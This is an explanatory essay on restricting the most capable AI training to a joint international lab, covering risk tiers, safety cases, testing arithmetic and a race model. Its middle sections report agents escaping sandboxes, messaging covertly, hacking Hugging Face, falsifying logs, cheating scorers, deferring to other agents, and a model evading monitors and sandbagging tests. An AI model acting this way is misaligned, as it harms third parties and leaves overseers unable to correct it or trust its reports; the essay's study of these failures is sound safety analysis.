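# Restricting the training of the most capable AI models to a joint international lab while their controllability is unproven

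## What would be restricted, and under what conditions?

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would take the training of the most dangerous AI systems away from companies and individual governments and give it to a joint lab that many states own and run together. The clearest version is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It sketches a treaty that would sort AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the world. Systems in the lowest tier would face no common international rule. Developers would need a licence for systems in the second tier. Only the joint lab could build systems in the third, and nobody, including the joint lab, could build those in the fourth until someone found a way to make them safe enough.

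The tiers are part of a plan for a framework convention, in which states first agree on aims, principles and a procedure, and then negotiate separate protocols that they can sign one at a time. The UN climate convention is an example. CIGI's convention could have protocols on subjects such as access to AI, sharing its economic gains, and military use. Cass-Beggs and colleagues put the tiers in the protocol they want early, on "Global Public Safety and Security Risks from AI". It covers the danger of people using AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, and the danger of people losing control of the AI itself. They give it priority because the harm could run to millions or even billions of deaths and might be only a few years away, and because every state has an interest in avoiding it.

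### What a training run produces

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units in which the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A training run is the computation that feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when its output is wrong. The first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Later stages refine the result, often by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

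Training a model produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training run. Restricting who may train a dangerous system therefore achieves little unless the trainer can also protect the weights from theft.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and more capability can bring more risk. Most of the treaty proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) therefore set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which their rules apply. The European Union's AI Act, for comparison, places general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, in its "systemic risk"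 class. Limits on compute are also more practical to enforce because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, which makes them easier to count and withhold than ideas or data.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues instead define CIGI's tiers by risk, and treat FLOP as one of several indicators of a system's tier. Risk is closer than compute to what people care about, but tiers based on it are harder to apply. An inspector can estimate how much computation a planned run will use, but can only forecast how dangerous the resulting model will be.

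### Why control can fail in careful hands

An AI system is aligned if its aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. It is controllable if people can direct, correct and stop it, whether or not it is aligned. A misaligned system causes limited problems, though possibly expensive ones, if its operators can reliably switch it off. Loss of control begins when a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it.

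Training can go wrong even when developers are careful. They reward what they can measure, which may differ slightly from what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI systems given feedback on their answers became better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that place" had led to identical behaviour, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's good performance which of the two it had learned.

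Testing is the natural remedy, but it has weaknesses too. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to deployment restrictions. Penalising such behaviour reduces it but can also teach a model to produce outputs that evade monitoring. A developer might follow all current recommended practices and still not know how the finished system will behave outside the laboratory.

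Even an aligned AI might not be controllable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reported on a post of 30 November 2026 in which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". People can hardly correct decisions they cannot follow. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that operators may hesitate to switch off a system on which financial markets depend, and that a system may copy itself faster than they can shut the copies down.

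Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a survey of expert views by Bengio and colleagues, some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. (Clare was a lead author of the CIGI paper and a lead writer of this survey, so the two are not wholly independent.) *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates loss of control "weakly plausible" based on evidence from systems available up to mid-2025. This rating grades the evidence, much of which comes from artificial settings, and does not estimate the probability. CIGI's proposal does not require settling the dispute in advance, since its restrictions are meant to vary with the answer.

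### The four tiers

Cass-Beggs and colleagues call their scheme illustrative. Its main principle is that restrictions should be proportional to risk, which they define as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, and should otherwise do as little damage as possible to innovation, privacy and liberty.

Tier one covers systems that pose a negligible risk to global public safety. States would need no common rules for them, though they might still harmonise their liability laws. Each government could decide whether to regulate these systems, because any harm they do is small enough for a government to handle.

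Tier two covers systems whose risk is manageable. Everyone who develops or uses one would need a licence. According to the paper's summary of the scheme, so would the companies that supply the computing power. National authorities could run the licensing, but to a global standard, which might include safety evaluations by outsiders and enough cybersecurity to protect the model weights from a determined thief. The standard would be global because a government cannot protect its citizens from a model that leaks out of a country with laxer rules.

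At tier three, only the joint lab could train or run the systems. Under this rule, called exclusivity, no outside company or government could develop them, and a member state could not take a finished model home and operate it there. The tier's label, "tolerable" risk, can mislead, since these systems are more dangerous than the "manageable" ones below them and are tolerable only inside the joint lab. Cass-Beggs and colleagues justify exclusivity solely on the grounds that competing companies or countries may cut corners on safety, while a lab without rivals has less cause to hurry. They do not claim that the joint lab's scientists would be more skilful than anyone else's.

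Tier four covers systems of unacceptable risk, which nobody could develop anywhere until adequate safety and control mechanisms had reduced the risk to a tolerable level. Removing competition would not be enough, because even a lab with no rivals and unlimited time should not build something it cannot control. However, the draft's possible obligations on states include a duty not to allow such systems "unless authorized to do so by the international community", an exception that is hard to reconcile with a tier supposedly closed to all.

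Placing a system in a tier requires a political judgement about how much risk to accept and a technical judgement about how much risk the system poses. For the first, Cass-Beggs and colleagues look to industries such as nuclear power that already work to numerical limits. They concede that methods for the second are in their infancy. Where scientists disagree, they propose that regulators rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. Uncertainty alone could therefore push a system up a tier, and a developer who wanted it lower would have to provide better evidence. Cass-Beggs and colleagues intend this to motivate developers to improve the science.

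### The five institutions

Someone has to make these judgements and act on them. The protocol would divide the work among five bodies, either new or adapted from existing ones:

- The council, a political body, would set the risk thresholds, choose priorities for joint development and decide on enforcement.
- The commission, a scientific body, would assess the risk of each type of system and revise its assessments as technology and safety methods changed.
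- The agency would write the licensing standards, accredit the national bodies that apply them and monitor whether states comply.
- The laboratory would run the only computing facility allowed to train systems above the licensed limit, and would do safety research on behalf of all members.
- The adjudicator would rule on disputes between states and recommend remedies or penalties to the council.

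Parts of CIGI's proposal had appeared before. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a collaborative to spread access to advanced AI, and a safety project to bring leading researchers together. CIGI's commission and agency closely resemble the first two, but its laboratory differs more from the safety project. Ho and colleagues thought their project might work in parallel with industry, and worried that it would struggle to get access to companies' models and would draw safety researchers away from where those models were. CIGI's laboratory would replace industry above a certain threshold. It would hold the most dangerous permitted models itself, so safety researchers would have a reason to work there.

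### Two possible futures

How much the joint lab would actually do depends on events. Cass-Beggs and colleagues illustrate this with two deliberately simplified scenarios.

In one scenario, AI advances more slowly than expected and researchers make breakthroughs in controlling it. Few systems, if any, could then cause a global catastrophe. National governments would handle most of the work, with common standards for areas such as cybersecurity and rules against openly releasing models that could do widespread harm. Few or no models would be reserved for the joint lab, and the top tier would be empty.

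In the other scenario, AI advances rapidly and nobody has found a reliable way to control or align it. Many of the most advanced systems would be too dangerous for any single company or government to produce, so only the joint lab would be allowed to build them. Even the lab would forgo the most powerful training runs it could carry out, because the resulting systems might escape human control.

The restriction could loosen or tighten as conditions change. A breakthrough in safety research would move systems to lower tiers, where ordinary developers could work on them under licence. Cheaper computing or more efficient algorithms could move systems to higher tiers. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that such changes would let many more people, some of them irresponsible or malicious, produce AI with dangerous capabilities. Safeguards designed for a few companies may fail once hundreds can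 build the same model.

### Exclusivity and holding back are separate claims

The proposal makes two claims, and it is possible to accept one without the other. The first is that only a joint lab should train certain systems, which is a claim about competition and about whom the world can trust with a dangerous technology. The second is that some systems should not be trained even there, which depends on how well researchers understand how to control such systems.

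One can support a joint lab without supporting a conditional limit on capabilities, and vice versa. A government that thinks loss of control far-fetched might see no reason for a joint lab to slow down, but still want one to keep AI-designed weapons out of its rivals' hands. OpenAI's position of November 2026 leans the other way, accepting a conditional limit but leaving training with separate companies. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. It also wants limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could change as confidence in safety grows. This is close to CIGI's top tier. But Altman and Brockman also want many companies to compete and succeed, because they see competition as a protection against the concentration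 of power in one organisation.

CIGI's paper does not develop either claim into a working treaty, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe their recommendations as preliminary. They give no FLOP figure for any tier and no voting rule for the council. They leave open how much assurance of safety to demand, who would measure it, and whether it is technically possible for a technology without precedent. They also leave to later work the procedures for monitoring and enforcement, and how to persuade states to join. They wrote in 2024 that much of the technology for detecting how people around the world use computing power was not yet ready.

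These gaps would matter little in the slow scenario, where the joint lab has almost nothing to guard. In the fast scenario, the licensing system would have to stop every member from producing a dangerous model and keep everyone outside it from getting the computing power to make one.

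## What would prove a system controllable, and what does the evidence show?

Placing a system in one of CIGI's tiers requires an agreed way to judge whether people can control it. Older hazardous industries use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Besides reporting test results, the developer has to explain why they are good grounds for expecting safety, so an auditor can challenge the reasoning as well as the results.

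*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Suppose a company wants to use an AI agent (a model that carries out long series of actions with software tools) to write code on its internal network. The objective might be to keep the chance that the agent copies its own weights to an outside computer below some figure. The argument might be that the agent lacks the skill to do this, and the evidence might be its failed attempts in tests. The scope would be this model, on this network, with these tools. If the company connects the network to the internet or gives the agent ten times as long to work, the case no longer applies.

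The easiest argument to support is that a system is unable to cause catastrophic harm. For example, a model that cannot find flaws in a well-protected computer will not break into one, whatever its aims. For more capable systems, a developer has to argue that safeguards will hold or that the system will not use its abilities to cause such harm. The second argument is about alignment, and good behaviour in training is weak evidence for it, as the coin-collecting agent showed.

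Proposals also differ on when the developer has to make the case. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the scientists' forum International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), calls for a high-confidence safety case, open to independent audit, before a developer deploys a model above set capability thresholds. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* adds that for sufficiently advanced systems the case should also cover the developer's own incentives and lines of accountability. CIGI's top tier requires proof earlier, because it forbids development as well as deployment. That requirement is harder to meet because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the evidence would have to come from smaller models, forecasts of the new model's capabilities, and tests of the facility that will contain it.

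### What one in 10,000 would take

Cass-Beggs and colleagues illustrate numerical safety limits with nuclear plants, where the chance of severe core damage typically has to be below one in 10,000 per year. They do not propose that figure for AI, but it helps show how much evidence such a limit requires.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence that p is below one in 10,000 needs enough trials that a system exactly at the limit would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

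(0.9999)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

That is about 30,000 trials without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is three divided by the failure rate. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 47,000.

For a nuclear plant, a trial is one reactor running for one year. A fleet of 400 reactors would have to run for 75 years without severe core damage to complete 30,000 successful trials. Regulators cannot wait that long, so engineers calculate much of the risk from component failure rates and how those failures combine.

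Setting a failure limit for AI first requires deciding what counts as a trial. If each task is a trial, a limit of one failure in 10,000 would be very lax, allowing a system that performs a million tasks a year to fail about 100 times. Keeping the yearly chance of any failure below one in 10,000 would require a failure rate of about one in ten billion per task. Establishing that rate by testing alone would take about 30 billion trials without a failure. A regulator might reasonably accept a higher rate for small failures and reserve the strict limit for catastrophes. However, testers cannot run a catastrophe as a test, so they have to count milder misbehaviour and argue about how often it would lead to something worse.

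### Why AI tests provide less than they seem to

Independent test runs are hard to achieve. Suppose a developer runs each of 300 tasks 100 times. If failure depends almost entirely on the task, those 30,000 runs provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 100. Failures did cluster by task in July 2026, when agents undergoing a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked another company. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack came from those 198.

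Real use also differs from tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had seen, and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

The difference can also make a test too pessimistic. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same cybersecurity test. Adding the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. This is good evidence that safeguards matter, but the size of the reduction doesn't tell us how often the model still fails. If the original rate were one in ten, a 100-fold reduction would leave a rate of one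 in 1,000.

Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and more testing does not solve this third problem. The 30,000-trial calculation accounts for the possibility that a dangerous system behaves well in tests by chance. If a model behaves differently because it is being tested, another 30,000 trials of the same kind will repeat the same error.

Testers can manage with less data by testing each layer of protection separately, as nuclear engineers do. Suppose a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, fails to stop one escape attempt in 100, and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. If the failures are independent, both occur together once in 10,000 attempts, and a tester can check each layer with about 300 trials. But if the monitor misses one in ten of the attempts that defeat the sandbox, the combined rate is one in 1,000. This is a realistic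 worry with AI because an agent, unlike a broken valve in a power station, can look for a way around the backup. An agent skilled enough to defeat the sandbox may also be better than average at avoiding the monitor.

### Is such proof possible at all?

The most fundamental objection is that it may be impossible to obtain such assurance for a technology without precedent. Cass-Beggs and colleagues left this question open, citing John Downer's 2024 book *Rational Accidents*. There are good reasons for doubt. A new technology has no operating record. Engineers can calculate its risk from its components only if they know how each one fails, and no table of failure rates exists for the billions of weights in a neural network. Developers also replace their models within months, so a good record for one model provides only limited evidence about the next.

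A defender of safety cases can reply that such cases need not rest on test statistics. Inability arguments and some physical barriers work without any theory of a model's aims. For example, running a model on a computer with no internet connection limits what it can do even if nobody understands it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think reliable, reproducible ways to measure a model's risk might arrive within years, citing rapid advances in evaluation and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

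These replies are good for modest systems in tight confinement but weaker for a very capable agent that is useful because it has tools, time and access. If no evidence could satisfy the standard for such an agent, "prohibited until safe" would in practice be a permanent ban. Regulators who set the standard should tell developers what evidence would meet it.

CIGI's draft gives a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" as one example of an adequate level of safety, and would let governments consider benefits such as faster medical research when they set a risk limit. A society might accept weaker proof for a system that could prevent a pandemic than for one that writes advertisements.

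### Inability arguments are running out

As models become more capable, the easiest kind of safety case gets harder to write each year. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks, mostly in software, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three and a half hours. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

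Those numbers call for some caution. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and it warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model that succeeds half the time is also far from dependable. Still, the 16-hour limit offers little reassurance for a safety case, because it means the tasks cannot reliably measure the most capable models.

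Epoch AI, another research organisation, combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, roughly 16 points a year. That is close to the pace since 2024, so the index shows fast, steady growth. Neither the index nor METR's horizon shows when a model becomes dangerous.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI thinks its models have reached that point. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, rates the model "Critical" on the company's own risk scale. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore cannot argue that Astra is too weak to do serious damage, and has to rely on its safeguards and the model's alignment.

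### The Hugging Face incident

The most informative failure so far occurred during a test at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was running ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit software flaws, on several models, chiefly an internal research model it never intended to release. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do. The agents broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

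Signs of trouble had first appeared two months earlier. According to OpenAI, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal server in May, although the company had not enabled communication between them. Later that month, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy agent activity took the server offline. Security staff closed some gaps and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, but the people leading the response did not know the messages' significance, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI's technical report as an admission that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several warnings.

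The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that from 8 to 13 July about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was under way, over 90% took part.

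By 12 July the agents had obtained extensive access to Hugging Face's servers and some private data. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI staff investigated and began stopping the runs, and the next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

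Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' goals mainly from their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. (Words like "believed" are shorthand here for what appears in that text.) Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. Within hours they found a general method of producing the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

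The early press account was milder. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models had been looking for test answers, without malicious intent, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the later investigation's findings, supports part of this account, reporting that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

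Some agents' reasoning described the activity as unauthorised before they went ahead, so "just completing a task" makes them sound more innocent than they were. At least 20% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests aimed at the scorer, but the same falsification would also mislead a human investigator reading the records.

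OpenAI describes some agents that refused to join after recognising the activity as hacking, and others that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. One agent paused over whether the attack was permitted, then continued when another agent posted its approval. This matters for a safety case because the models had learned some restraint, but in many cases it did not hold under pressure from other agents.

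### What the investigations could not establish

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating to obtain rewards, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. It found that attempts to probe the computing environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. The company says, plausibly, that this "may have contributed" to what happened in July.

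No outsider has tested it. The terms Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and the company's planned fixes. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

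Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read, with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. The agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. Wijk and colleagues saw no case of Sol lying, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An investigation that depends on the model under suspicion would be awkward evidence in any safety case.

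Loss of control means that agents act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. OpenAI's agents met the first condition. The company did not stop them for at least eleven days, mainly because it did not understand what they were doing. Once it did, it was able to shut runs down. The incident was closer to a failure of oversight than to a demonstration that the agents could not be stopped. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", evidence that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed that it was a major warning shot and added that it might be the last.

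OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at least 0.7% of them, far more than one in 10,000. But the agents recruited one another, ran with reduced safeguards and often had impossible tasks. The figure therefore shows how badly that setup could fail, and can't be used as the failure rate for an ordinary product or a better-guarded laboratory.

Other companies had problems similar to OpenAI's. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wanted independent researchers to investigate the causes of the most serious ones. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had taken unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* (2026).

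### Better behaviour, less visible reasoning

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, provides evidence on both sides. OpenAI reports that it stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The sample is large by the standards of the earlier arithmetic, but Astra was still flagged. This result supports the claim that Astra improved on Sol, which is easier to establish than the claim that Astra is safe enough.

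Meanwhile, Astra's monitorability fell, meaning that people and software could less reliably detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected and sometimes got past the monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and stressed that the worrying results came largely from tests in which it had asked the model to evade monitors.

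The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. If a monitor caught 90% of serious misbehaviour in one model and 45% in the next, the flags would halve even if behaviour had not changed. There is no evidence that detection fell nearly that much in Astra's ordinary use, and OpenAI's other alignment tests also show improvement. But as models become harder to read, a fall in flags becomes weaker evidence of better behaviour.

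Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used "looped Transformers", a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that competitors would copy the technique and extend it until people could not follow models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

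OpenAI did not release Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as intended. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report in September 2026, said that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is encouraging that the tests found the problem before release, but the improvement in alignment from Sol to Astra evidently did not carry over reliably to the next model.

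OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases of its own. It also reports that the company requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and conducts a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use and then to public release. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and its frontier training runs have no live internet access. These measures are more demanding than a check before release, and they cover the stage at which the July incident occurred. OpenAI's own staff and a committee of its foundation's board still make the final judgement, whereas IDAIS wanted independent audits.

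### The case for ordinary engineering

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent sceptic of warnings that AI could escape control, regards the incidents as engineering failures. Much of the July record fits his view. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, left flaws in the systems meant to isolate them, did not run its usual monitors, and failed to pass an early warning to the people who needed it. Engineers know how to work on each of these problems. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

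That last claim would be stronger if someone outside OpenAI had checked it. It concerns a past event whose details the company already knew, and a monitor from August rather than one running in July. The monitoring has also had gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

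OpenAI's diagnosis also goes further than LeCun's. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, the company concluded that the July incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, and traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months earlier. Stronger containment would have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face, but weak containment does not explain why so many tried to get there, or why some continued after noting that they had no permission.

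The dispute is partly about words, since making an AI system controllable is itself an engineering problem. LeCun and his critics disagree about whether familiar methods will be enough as models improve. In September, despite the new precautions, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training. During the pause, it used teams of agents to attack its defences, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws this revealed before resuming training on 1 October. The smaller incident and faster response are grounds for optimism, but the model had exploited another flaw that the company did not know about, so the events since July do not settle the disagreement.

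Anthropic's assessment is more reassuring. It rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September 2026, as "low". It also found that using its AI had not produced a sustained doubling of research speed, which is evidence against AI already driving a runaway acceleration in its own development. Anthropic was judging its own product and work, but its findings still deserve some weight, particularly as it has also disclosed unfavourable incidents. However, a "low" rating is hard to compare with a limit such as one in 10,000 a year, and a modest effect on research speed in 2026 doesn't show what later models might do.

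AI may also help close the gap between capability and control. Researchers are trying to automate parts of alignment research, and some related safety work already depends on AI. OpenAI's attacking agents found real flaws in its defences, including one in a widely used data-compression tool. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have finished their investigation in time without AI analysts, but they thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. Finding software flaws is also easier to hand over to AI than checking whether another model is trustworthy, because a person can confirm a flaw much more easily.

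### "Unproven" and "uncontrollable"

Whether control is unproven depends on the system and its setting. A weak model that answers questions about recipes, with no tools or internet access, does not need 30,000 trials because it cannot do much harm. It is fair to call control unproven for the most capable agents working for long periods with tools, and for the stronger systems that companies hope to train next. Developers have found serious failures that earlier tests missed, monitors have become less reliable under adversarial conditions, and outsiders have not verified some of the most important fixes. OpenAI does not yet fully rely on alignment during training.

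"Shown to be uncontrollable" is a much stronger claim, and the evidence does not support it. One failure can refute a safety case for a particular arrangement, as happened in July with OpenAI's test environment, without showing that every better arrangement would fail too. The operators stopped the agents once they understood what was happening, some agents refused to take part, and adding ordinary product safeguards greatly reduced the misbehaviour. Showing that a class of systems is uncontrollable would require a convincing argument that no practicable combination of training, confinement and monitoring could work. Such an argument might begin with Altman and Brockman's worry about systems "vastly beyond our understanding", but that worry concerns systems far beyond those of 2026.

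A finding that control is unproven can change with better evidence, so a regulator should next ask for, for example, outside verification of OpenAI's repairs or long monitored trials that report how many agents ran and how many misbehaved. Results from one model would also have to hold up in its successor, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed that step.

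## Why bar both companies and governments, and permit one joint lab?

Doubts about control do not settle who should train the most capable systems. A regulator could leave the work with companies and demand better evidence from each of them. The case for exclusivity therefore adds an argument about competition:

1. An accident with a dangerous system, or the theft of one, can harm people in every country, including those who had no part in building it.
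2. Developers with rivals gain by skimping on safety, because caution can cost them the lead.
3. Checks on a finished model may come too late, because the system can do harm during training or testing.
4. Dangerous training should therefore move to a body that has no rival, and nobody else should do it.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues object that a small, unrepresentative group in rich countries now makes decisions that put everyone at risk. That is a good reason to give more countries a say, but it does not require a single lab, because those countries could agree on rules for many labs.

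The claim about late checks comes from *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes an exclusive international lab. It points out that the world does not wait for someone to build a biological weapon before controlling it. An AI system might improve rapidly during training, so the paper calls for constant oversight and a way to abort a run that shows signs of danger. Two events at OpenAI in 2026 lend this some support, because a check before release would have missed both. Its agents were exchanging unauthorised messages during training in May, and the main model behind the July attack was one the company never meant to release. But an inspector stationed at OpenAI could also have stopped a run, so this is an argument for earlier checks. The case for a single lab depends mostly on how competition affects safety.

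### A race in which caution costs the lead

The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses only its level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster, however careful the losers were.

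A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it does not mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those happen one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost:

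s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n).

Every team chooses complete safety if μ/(e × n) is more than 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

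| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less enmity between teams reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. To their surprise, the danger grows when teams know more about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Extra teams reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely beats many others. Armstrong and colleagues still think that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

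The percentages apply only within the model and don't estimate the real chance of disaster. The model's only drawback to safety is that a team may lose the race, so a team without rivals would automatically choose complete safety. The model therefore explains how rivalry makes developers less careful, but it assumes that a lab without rivals would be safe. A real joint lab would have a limited budget, impatient member states and scientists who make mistakes, and complete safety might be impossible.

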